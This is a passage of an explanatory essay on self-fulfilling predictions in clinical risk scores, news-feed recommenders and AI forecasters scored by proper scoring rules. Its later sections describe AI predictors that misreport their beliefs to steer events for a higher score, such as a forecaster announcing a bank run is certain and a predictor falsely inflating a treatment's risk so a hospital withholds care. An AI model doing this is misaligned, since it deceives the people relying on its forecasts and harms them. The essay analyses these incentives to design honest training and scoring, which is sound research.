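Each flagged patient's score in the example was the system's own estimate that the patient would probably die, and the patient did die, so no single score was false. The false belief comes from the record as a whole. A doctor who has seen 100 flags followed by 100 deaths will naturally conclude that flagged patients could not have been saved, but 20 of them could have been. The record would look the same if all 100 had been beyond help, or only 50, so it contains no evidence of how many could have been saved. A doctor who trusts the score more because no flagged patient has ever recovered is, as King and Mertens put it, mistaking a lack of feedback for good feedback.

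When an optimistic prognosis is wrong, doctors may see the patient survive with severe brain damage and the family in distress. But when treatment is stopped, they never find out whether the patient would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues worry that this imbalance will push doctors and researchers towards ever more pessimistic predictions.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many such patients there are. They asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one US centre. In 867 of these, doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment. Three or four experts discussed each case and then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive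 if life support had continued.

In 64 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more, and in 16 percent all of them did. But the median estimate was below 1 percent, and every expert put the chance at 10 percent or more for only 18 patients. If these estimates are right, far fewer than 20 in 100 would have survived. The estimates may be too low, though, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had themselves learned from years of the same one-sided feedback.

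Better evidence comes from patients whom doctors kept treating. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. Single warning signs in the first week were unreliable. Among patients who later had a good outcome, 17 percent of those tested for eye reflexes had lacked normal ones, and 10.5 percent of those whose brain waves were recorded had shown a highly abnormal pattern. But none of the 16 patients with at least two warning signs by day 14 had a good outcome.

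Even if one in ten such patients could recover, a group of sixteen would contain no recoveries almost a fifth of the time. But larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where care was rarely or never withdrawn, also found no false alarms when two recommended tests agreed. The pessimistic belief may therefore be nearly true of patients with two bad signs in the second week, but false of some patients with one bad sign in the first. A hospital that withdraws care from both groups cannot discover this difference from its own records.

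A hospital can also select a score for its effect without meaning to. Suppose it tries two scores, each of which would be correct for 80 of every 100 patients it flags if those patients received full care. Doctors find the first score more convincing and withdraw care from patients it flags, but they ignore the second. After a year, the records show a precision of 100 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second. The hospital keeps the first because it seems more accurate, but the difference exists only because doctors withdrew care.

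### What a trial or a causal model would need

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a score the way drugs are tested. In a cluster-randomised trial, some doctors or hospitals, chosen at random, have access to the score and others do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. If the hospitals without the score continued full care, the trial would reveal the 20 extra deaths. Such a trial is expensive and needs many doctors or hospitals. It can also take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the end.

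A trial also compares the score only with what doctors would otherwise do. If hospitals without the score already withdraw care from the same 100 patients because of an older test, 100 patients die in each group and the new score appears harmless. To find out whether the prognosis was right, doctors would have to keep treating patients they expect to do badly. Mertens and colleagues think this is arguably wrong, because it risks producing the outcome that the patient and family want to avoid.

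Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding a new test's results from the doctors who decide on treatment, but only 9 of 73 studies in one review reported doing so. Even then, doctors may withdraw care because of an older test, and the new test will seem to be right whenever it repeats the older test's false alarms. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of temperature control, forbids doctors from withdrawing care for a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours. The assessing doctor does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawing care. These rules make the comparison of treatments fairer and prevent some premature deaths, but doctors can still withdraw care after the assessment, so the trial does not show which of the later prognoses were wrong.

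Another approach is to have the model predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment, which is called "prediction under intervention". For the flagged patients, the model would ideally report a 20 percent chance of survival with full care and almost none without it. Doctors can still choose either course, whereas the election forecaster's "55 percent if nobody had seen this forecast" described a situation that no longer existed. Seeing both numbers would also correct the false belief, because doctors would learn that the prognosis depends on their decision.

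To produce them, the model needs data from large randomised trials, or from ordinary patient records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Researchers must also know what doctors did with the model's advice. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that recording whether a hospital used a model is not enough, because doctors may modify a recommendation or be unable to carry out the treatment they intended.

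If doctors withdrew care from every flagged patient, the hospital has no records of flagged patients who were fully treated, and no statistical adjustment can show how many would have survived with full treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients may have been younger or healthier than the rest, so their survival could make the others' chances look better than they were. Mertens and colleagues propose working with hospitals in countries where withdrawal of care is uncommon. Differences in the quality of intensive care would complicate the comparison, and doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die.

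## A news feed ordered by predicted clicks

A doctor reads a risk score and then decides what to do about it. In a news feed, a program uses the predictions to select what a person sees next, without anyone reading them.

The software that chooses the posts, called a recommender system, has two main parts. A model estimates how likely a user is to click on, like or reply to each post, and a rule uses these estimates to rank the posts and select those at the top. X (2026) describes this division in the notes to its published code. A neural network estimates the probability of 15 actions, such as liking a post or blocking its author. A separate component multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, and adds the results to give the post a score. The program then shows the posts with the highest scores.

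Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the estimates as a forecasting task and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". The weights X published in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Those it published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5. Suppose the system estimates that a user has a 20 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, against 4 percent and 2 percent for post B. Under the 2023 weights, B ranks first, by 0.29 to 0.235. If the reply weight is 5 and the like weight is still 0.5, the same estimates put A first, by 0.15 to 0.12.

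The simplest feed shows the posts with the highest estimated chance of a click. Real feeds also filter out some posts and mix in advertisements, and *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on these systems, says that no real platform optimises only for engagement.

### When every estimate is right

Suppose Ruth uses an app with two kinds of post, gardening tips and clips of people from the party she opposes shouting at strangers. At first she has a 20 percent chance of clicking on a gardening tip and a 22 percent chance of clicking on a clip. The model estimates both correctly, so the rule fills her feed with clips.

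Each week of clips raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 4 percentage points, because she starts to follow the quarrels. At the start she guesses, correctly, that 10 percent of the party's supporters shout like this. Because every supporter in her feed is shouting, her guess moves a tenth of the way towards 100 percent each week. The company retrains the model weekly, so its estimates stay current as her clicking changes.

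| Start of week | Estimated chance of clicking on a clip | True chance | Ruth's guess at the share who behave this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 38% | 38% | 41% |

The model has made no errors, and every clip may be genuine. But Ruth's tastes have changed, and she now thinks that four in ten supporters behave this way instead of one in ten. If the rule had shown her only gardening tips, and these had not changed her, the estimates would have stayed at 20 and 22 percent and been just as accurate. The company could not tell from the model's accuracy which feed had misled her.

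The rule in this example uses only predictions one step ahead. It shows clips in the first week because they are slightly more likely to get a click that week, and the later rise in clicks is a side effect. A system that planned ahead might show clips to cause that rise, even if gardening tips would get more clicks at first. Engineers can try to prevent this by training a system only on its immediate results.

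### Whether a short-sighted learner stays short-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran the first direct test of whether a learner that is meant to be short-sighted comes to change its users. They start with a recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its accuracy by learning to predict users better or by making them easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

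In their simplest test, which they call a unit test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is not random at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The score is the squared error, so a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average error now but reduces the error later. A learner that adjusts only to its current error should never make that trade.

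A second test uses a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects loses half a point per step. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

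Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer training loop, which adjusts or selects the learners according to their results. They used population-based training, a common method that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In these tests, it also randomly changed how fast each one learned. With large populations, the learners often failed, especially when the copying was frequent.

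Each learner still adjusted only to its immediate results, and the measure of success had not changed. But a learner whose earlier moves had made its present task easier scored better, so the outer loop copied it. A different outer loop, which adjusted learners according to their total reward over several steps, had the same effect.

A system can also fail without an outer loop, as Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, did when it learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating. The researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this mistake possible.

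They then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click on, and the service chose the top article at random, weighted by the predicted probabilities. They programmed the simulation so that seeing a topic at the top made that type of user more interested in it, and users returned more often if the top article interested them. They ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that replaced the least accurate fifth every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

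With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly, typically leaving a single type after a few hundred steps. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more drift than ordinary training above about 60 percent accuracy and less drift below it. They interpret this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

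The experiment shows that selecting predictors only for accuracy can favour those that change people, if the predictors are tested on people they have already influenced. It doesn't show how much real services change their users, because the researchers built in some drift and the pattern held only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first learner's own score does not improve. In the unit tests, this made learners behave much like ordinary ones, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce drift in the news service. The copies of the service developed different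 audiences, so a recommender that had learned to predict one audience was poorly suited to the next.

### Measuring a shift in tastes before release

Another approach is to predict how a recommender will change people before it is released. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers users' preferences and how they change, and can then simulate the same users under a new recommender.

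A company also needs a standard for judging the change, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare against both the preferences users had at the start and those they would have developed if the system had shown them random items. They then ask how much users would have valued their later choices under each set of preferences. A large drop gives the company a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the recommender did harm.

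They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. A short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 for engagement, and one trained to maximise engagement over time scored 7.49. Judged by users' original preferences, the short-sighted recommender's choices scored 1.99 and the long-term recommender's scored −0.08. The long-term recommender had moved users to tastes that made them easy to engage. The short-sighted one pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

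Adding the two standards to the long-term recommender's training objective raised its score, as measured by users' original preferences, to 6.21. Engagement fell 30 percent, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might not accept it.

A real company cannot observe true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. In the simulation, the model's estimate for the unpenalised long-term recommender was too high, totalling 8.91 across the three measures when the true total was 6.33, but the model still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. The method also tracks tastes rather than beliefs about the world, so it could detect Ruth's growing interest in quarrels but not her mistake about how common they are.

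### What experiments on real feeds have measured

Researchers have good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets in random order without knowing which was which. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the recent ones, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and the people who wrote them expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

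Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. They liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but the ranked political tweets less, so the algorithm was not simply showing people the political tweets they said they wanted. The ratings measure reactions to one tweet at a time, not whether the feeling lasted or whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

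Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap between what people say they value and what the ranking promotes. Among 715 American users, stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted within those posts. The second correlation was clearly negative for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

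Replies may explain part of the gap. Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps to argue, and X gives predicted replies a high weight. Correctly predicting an angry reply therefore raises a post's score just as predicting a friendly one would. Epstein and colleagues suggest this could create a feedback loop, but have not tested it causally.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether feeds change people by randomly assigning 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment detected no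 effect on which party they supported.

Moving users off the algorithmic feed changed little. One likely reason is that they kept seeing accounts they had started following while using it. This may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. Comparing a user's feed with and without ranking today could therefore miss a change that the ranking caused years before.

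Other researchers have reordered feeds without the platforms' help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepts each batch of posts from X and reorders the political ones before the user sees them. After ten days with fewer hostile posts near the top, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing party narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

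The largest such experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also measured beliefs. It used an extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants had either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed with added news or one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Across the five alternatives, the gap in feelings narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and a broader index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, and time on Facebook fell by a similar amount.

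Stray and colleagues asked participants how widely they thought people supported partisan violence, which is close to the question Ruth gets wrong, and tested their knowledge of the news. Neither their estimates nor their knowledge changed detectably. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The study also compared the usual feed with a modified one, so it cannot show what years of the usual feed had already done to people's beliefs.

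There is some evidence from other settings that exposure can create false beliefs. In experiments cited by Krueger and colleagues, people rated false but plausible news stories as more accurate if they had seen them just once before. For whole feeds, there is strong evidence of changes in what people see and some evidence of changes in their feelings and opinions, but no experiment described here found a change in factual beliefs. The effect on Ruth's beliefs is plausible, but nobody has shown it on a real platform.

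### Who selects the posts

In Ruth's case, the model's output matches its estimate, and she ends up with a false belief. The feed showed her the clips because they were likely to make her click, so it selected them for their effect on her. But the ranking rule, not the model, made that selection. The model would give the same estimates to a rule that showed the least clickable posts, or to a researcher who only wanted to study what people click on.

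Li and Gao give a larger example of how much the ranking rule affects what people see. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 election. Posts linking to unreliable sources got a larger share of their engagement from quick reactions such as likes, and a smaller share from replies. Changing the ranking weights did little to reduce the advantage these posts had, and sometimes increased it. A new rule that held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage considerably, without any other change. Li and Gao measured exposure in the simulation, not what anyone believed.

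One could object that the division between model and rule is artificial, because a recommender has both things the deception argument needs, an accurate model of people and a procedure that picks outputs by their effects. This is a good reason not to call the whole recommender harmless. If a feed regularly creates false beliefs in the pursuit of clicks, it deceives by Park and colleagues' definition, even if engineers wrote the model and the rule as separate programs. But the model alone does not pursue clicks, so it does not follow that the model deceives.

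Even for the whole feed, whether it counts as deceptive can depend on why people click. Ruth clicks more because she has started to follow the quarrels, and her false belief is a by-product that earns the company nothing. If she clicked more because she had come to believe her opponents were dangerous, the company would profit from her mistake. The feed would then also meet the standard of Fallis and Lewis, who require the sender to benefit from misleading the receiver, although the rule's code would be the same.

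A company can also choose a predictor for its effects, as the clinic owner did with the waiting-time model. Suppose Ruth had started with a 23 percent chance of clicking on a gardening tip and a 22 percent chance of clicking on a clip. An accurate model would have filled her feed with gardening tips, but a faulty one that put the clips at 25 percent would have filled it with clips. After a week of clips, her true chance of clicking on one would have risen to 26 percent. If the company tried both models on similar users for a month, the faulty one would bring more clicks. By then, retraining would have made it accurate, so an engineer who checked it would find nothing wrong.

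Here the company's staff do what the program does in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Milli and colleagues note that platforms do run such trials to find the ranking that keeps the most users coming back.

Selection of this kind can also make a predictor's outputs wrong. A learner that fails the number test predicts more than 0.5 for a quantity that averages zero, because the error makes its later task easier. This is not clearly a case of a system misreporting what it believes, since the learner consists of little more than its two predictions and has no better estimate for them to contradict. A larger model might have a better estimate, and its output could then differ from it.

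An outsider would need to know whether the company tested a feed's predictor on old records or on people already using it to find out whether the predictor was selected in this way. Published code is unlikely to show this. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where it depends on models, settings or other components missing from the release. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even a complete release might not include the trial results that led the company to keep one model and discard another.

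## A bank-run forecast rewarded for accuracy

In the news feed, the ranking rule or the company selected outputs for their effects, and the model only supplied estimates. A predictor could make that selection itself if it tried to maximise its forecasts' score and knew that they change what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out what such a predictor would announce. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

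An "oracle AI" is a proposed advanced system that answers questions and does not pursue goals of its own. Its developers would need a way to reward it for good answers, and the usual way to reward a probability forecast is to score it against the outcome.

### Scores that reward honesty

One obvious scoring rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, and says so, gets 0.7 points if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. That averages 0.58, while saying 100 percent would average 0.7.

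A scoring rule is proper if no announcement has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower one. The quadratic rule achieves this by subtracting a penalty for confidence:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities)

The honest forecaster still expects 0.58 points, but saying 60 percent now earns 0.56 on average and saying 100 percent earns 0.40. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, awards the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who calls something impossible loses infinitely many points if it happens. Developers use this rule, with the sign reversed, to train language models.

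Both rules pay an honest forecaster more when an event is easier to predict. Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, the forecaster announces a probability p for one of them, and its true probability is q. The expected quadratic score is then

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The first two terms measure predictability. They add up to 0.5 if the event is a coin toss and 1 if it is certain. The last term is the penalty for error. A forecaster who cannot affect q can improve its score only by telling the truth, which reduces the penalty. A forecaster who can affect q can also earn points by making the event more predictable.

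### What the highest score requires

In the bank example, announcing a probability p makes the true chance of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table shows the quadratic scores for these announcements and two others.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Points for predictability | Points lost for error | Expected score |
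|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This is false, because the chance of a run is then 94.6 percent, but the forecaster loses very little for the error and gains much more from the panic. If it had announced 10 percent, it would have been exactly right and the bank would probably have survived.

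The forecaster can score higher by departing slightly from the honest forecast at a fixed point. If it announces 91 percent instead of 90, the true chance rises to 90.6 percent. The outcome becomes more predictable, which adds about 0.01 points to the score, while the error in the forecast subtracts about 0.00003. The gain grows in proportion to the shift in the true chance, but the penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is negligible when the error is small.

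Starting from 10 percent, the same trade-off pushes the forecast down. A forecaster that improved its announcement in small steps would stop near 3 percent, where the true chance of a run is about 8 percent, so it would understate the danger. It would discover that announcing certainty scores higher only if it searched more widely.

The logarithmic rule makes announcing certainty too risky, but it does not prevent the misreport. Under that rule, the best announcement is about 97 percent, which makes the true chance about 94 percent.

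*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post that Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson worked on, explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to buying shares that pay a dollar if the event happens, at steadily rising prices, until the price equals the probability the trader assigns to the event. A trader who has already bought many shares wants the event to happen. If buying one more share at a slight loss makes the event more likely, the other shares can gain enough value to cover the loss, so the trader keeps buying after the price has passed their honest estimate.

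For the forecaster that announces certainty, the answers to all three questions in the first section are yes. Its output differs from its own estimate, readers who trust it believe a run is certain when it is not, and the system selected the output for its effect. It also meets the main conditions of Ward and co-authors' definition of deception. If the chance of a run were going to be 94.6 percent regardless of its forecast, it would announce 94.6 percent, so it announces 100 percent to bring that chance about.

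### What repeated retraining does instead

Developers could use the same scoring rule to train a predictor that does not behave like this. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks in batches. After each batch, the developers retrain the AI to announce the share of those banks that had a run.

If the AI first announces 50 percent, 47.6 percent of the banks in the first batch have a run, so it announces 47.6 percent for the second batch. That announcement leads to runs at 44.6 percent of the banks in the second batch. After ten rounds the announcement has fallen below 12 percent, and it settles at 10 percent. If the AI starts at 70 percent, 71.8 percent of the banks in the first batch have a run, and the announcement rises to 88 percent after ten rounds and settles at 90 percent. The announcement settles at 10 percent if it starts anywhere below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it starts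 anywhere above.

Treutlein and Hudson explain the difference in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Each round of retraining takes the observed outcomes as given and selects the announcement that would have scored best against them, whereas a score-maximiser chooses the announcement that will score best once its effect on the outcome is included. Retraining never compares 10 percent with 90 percent, so where it ends up depends only on where it started.

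Once retraining has settled, the announced chance of a run matches the true chance, so readers' beliefs about it are accurate. But a 90 percent chance is almost as bad for the banks as a 94.6 percent chance. A newspaper that happened to start with a forecast of 70 percent would keep causing runs and find nothing wrong in its records.

Retraining, like the repeated corrections to the election forecast, settles at a fixed point only if people's reactions near it are mild enough. In the bank example, a one-point change in the announcement near 60 percent changes the true chance of a run by more than a point, so retraining moves away from that fixed point. If reactions are strong or sudden everywhere, the announcement may never settle.

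Some other training methods lead to the score-maximising answer. Developers might try various announcements on comparable banks, record the average score of each, and train the AI to make the ones that scored best. Announcing 100 percent would earn 0.892 on average, and announcing 10 percent would earn 0.820. Common reinforcement learning methods work roughly like this. So does an outer loop that keeps whichever learner has scored best over a long period, as in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. None of these methods requires a model of depositors, because the scores already reflect how depositors behave.

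### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the result in the bank example does not depend on an unusual reaction function. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a case with only one fixed point where some other announcement scores higher. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best announcement is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 percent is zero.

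The reason is the same as for the step from 90 to 91 percent. At a fixed point, the inaccuracy of a tiny misreport barely lowers the score, so the misreport raises the score overall unless the gain from making the event more predictable is negligible too. Under the quadratic rule, that gain is negligible only if the fixed point is exactly 50 percent, where the event is least predictable, or if small changes in the announcement don't affect the event. A randomly drawn reaction function almost never meets either condition.

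The errors do have a limit. It depends on the scoring rule and on the reaction function's sensitivity, meaning the largest number of points by which the true chance can move when the announcement moves by one. For a quadratic score and two outcomes, the gap between the best announcement and the true chance is at most

sensitivity × (distance of the announcement from 50 percent)

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the gap can therefore come very close to its limit of 25 points. Suppose the only fixed point is 52 percent and every extra point in the announcement raises the true chance by half a point. The best announcement is then 100 percent, although the true chance is only 76 percent. This gives the forecaster an expected score of 0.520, compared with 0.501 for announcing 52 percent. The logarithmic rule allows smaller errors. For sensitivities up to 0.5, the largest error is roughly a fifth of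 the sensitivity, so a forecaster with a sensitivity of 0.25 could be off by about 5 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran a simulation with five possible outcomes, 1,000 random linear reaction functions and the quadratic rule. In the 948 runs left after they abandoned 52 that took too long, the average distance between the best announcement and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the runs the distance was above 0.138, or about 10 points each way. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even split between the five outcomes, and this mattered somewhat more than how strongly the forecast influenced events. Real reactions are not random linear functions, so the results give only a rough idea of the likely size of the problem.

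For events with two outcomes, a different proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The forecaster gains more from misreporting when the expected score of an honest report rises steeply with the probability, and loses more when that slope changes quickly. The error is therefore small under a rule whose slope changes very quickly relative to its size, such as an exponential. For example, if an honest report of a probability p earns e^(100p) points on average and the sensitivity is no more than 1, the best announcement is within one percentage point of the truth.

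The drawback is that this rule penalizes a given misreport about 17 million times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and an AI trained on such scores might learn to predict well only where the penalties are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with very small errors has this problem to some extent.

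The exponential rule would also give the forecaster a preference about whether the event happens. In the bank example, it leads the forecaster to announce about 91.5 percent, which makes the true chance of a run about 91 percent. The forecaster is almost honest but still causes the run, because the rule gives a higher reward when a run is likely than when it is unlikely. Reversing the rule would make the forecaster announce about 9 percent, but the designer must then know which outcome is better. The ordinary quadratic rule favours neither outcome, but among fixed points it favours those furthest from 50 percent.

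With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given sensitivity. The proof constructs a case in which the forecaster misreports in one direction to move events in another. For example, it might shift some probability between two kinds of bank failure with little loss of score, and depositors' reaction to the shift might make the overall outcome more predictable. For weak reactions, the smallest achievable error is at least proportional to the sensitivity, so the only general remedy within this framework is to reduce the forecaster's influence on events.

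### Fining a forecaster for misreporting

If the score cannot guarantee honesty, one could add a penalty for dishonesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers an expert who faces audits. The further the forecast is from the true chance, the more likely an auditor is to find a misreport and impose a fine.

Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance, and a forecast moves that chance halfway towards the announced figure. Without audits, the best announcement under the quadratic rule is 100 percent, which raises the true chance to 80 percent. Now suppose audits impose an expected fine of c times the square of the misreport. The best announcement falls to 70 percent when c is 1, and to 62 percent when c is 5. Chan proves that for any strictly proper rule, no finite fine brings the best announcement down to 60 percent. The expected fine for a very small misreport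 is too small to outweigh the gain, as was the penalty for error in the bank example.

The solution is to pay the expert a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy. The announcement then affects only the expected fine, which stays at zero if the expert tells the truth. Many human experts are paid in a similar way.

It is much less clear how this would work for an AI. Chan points out that nobody knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that an auditor who is more likely to catch large misreports must already know something about the true chance. An investigator may find emails showing that a bank analyst privately expected one thing and published another, but an auditor would need some way to read the real estimate of the newspaper's AI to catch it misreporting. A flat salary also gives the expert no reason to work at finding out the truth.

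Another difficulty is that Chan treats the chance of the event before the forecast as the truth. In the example above, this is also the fixed point. But Chan also models forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a confident prediction keeps a candidate's supporters at home. In that model, announcing a prior chance of 80 percent lowers the true chance to about 69 percent. The audits would therefore enforce a number that is wrong once people have read it, like the 55 percent in the election example.

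### Asking about each possible decision

Forecasts often affect events mainly through the decisions their readers make. The decision-maker can then ask what would happen under each option, as with the "prediction under intervention" proposed for medical risk scores. The answer for a given option should not change merely because someone has read it.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No prediction can be right, because any number above 70 percent makes the true risk 20 percent and any other number makes it 90. If the model were retrained on outcomes, its predictions would swing back and forth across the threshold. The prediction with the highest expected score is exactly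 70 percent, which is the highest number that does not trigger extra care, so nine in ten of these patients die.

If the hospital asks about both options, an honest predictor reports that the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. The hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.68. If the predictor instead reports a 95 percent risk with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, the risk is 90 percent as predicted, and the expected score is 0.82. The predictor scores higher by steering the hospital towards the more predictable option. Its false claim about extra care does not lower its score, because no patient receives the care and so nobody can test the claim.

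In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. With one predictor and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes and options alike, the decision-maker cannot be sure of always choosing the best option. A rule that favoured some outcomes could avoid the problem, but someone would have to specify which outcomes are good.

### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and to reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. Making events easier to predict helps every predictor equally, so a predictor can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

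Suppose two predictors advise the hospital, and each is rewarded with its own score minus the other's. For each option, the hospital believes whichever predictor gives the lower risk. If both are honest, both receive zero. If one falsely puts the risk with extra care at 95 percent and the other truthfully puts it at 20 percent, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor's expected score is then 0.68 and the dishonest one's is −0.445, so the dishonest predictor's expected reward is −1.125.

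The two predictors could also tell the same lie. The hospital would then withhold extra care, and they would again tie at zero. But either could gain 1.125 points by switching to the truth, so the shared lie is not stable. An overly hopeful forecast also fails, because it leads the hospital to choose the option the predictor is wrong about, and the honest rival gains points. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no predictor could do better by changing its own, the decision-maker chooses the best option and all the predictors are honest about it.

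Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition works for every decision-maker. An incentive to answer such questions honestly is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, so developers would have to build it in.

The guarantee covers only the option the decision-maker chooses. A predictor could tell the hospital that the risk without extra care is 50 percent when it is really 90. The hospital would still give the care, so nobody would test the claim, and the hospital would underestimate how much the care had helped. Very large lies are unstable, because a rival predictor can make the hospital try the neglected option and win. The decision-maker can rule out smaller lies by sometimes choosing at random among the options it would accept, excluding any that are clearly terrible.

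The method has other limits:

- The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, whereas real predictors have different information and make different mistakes.
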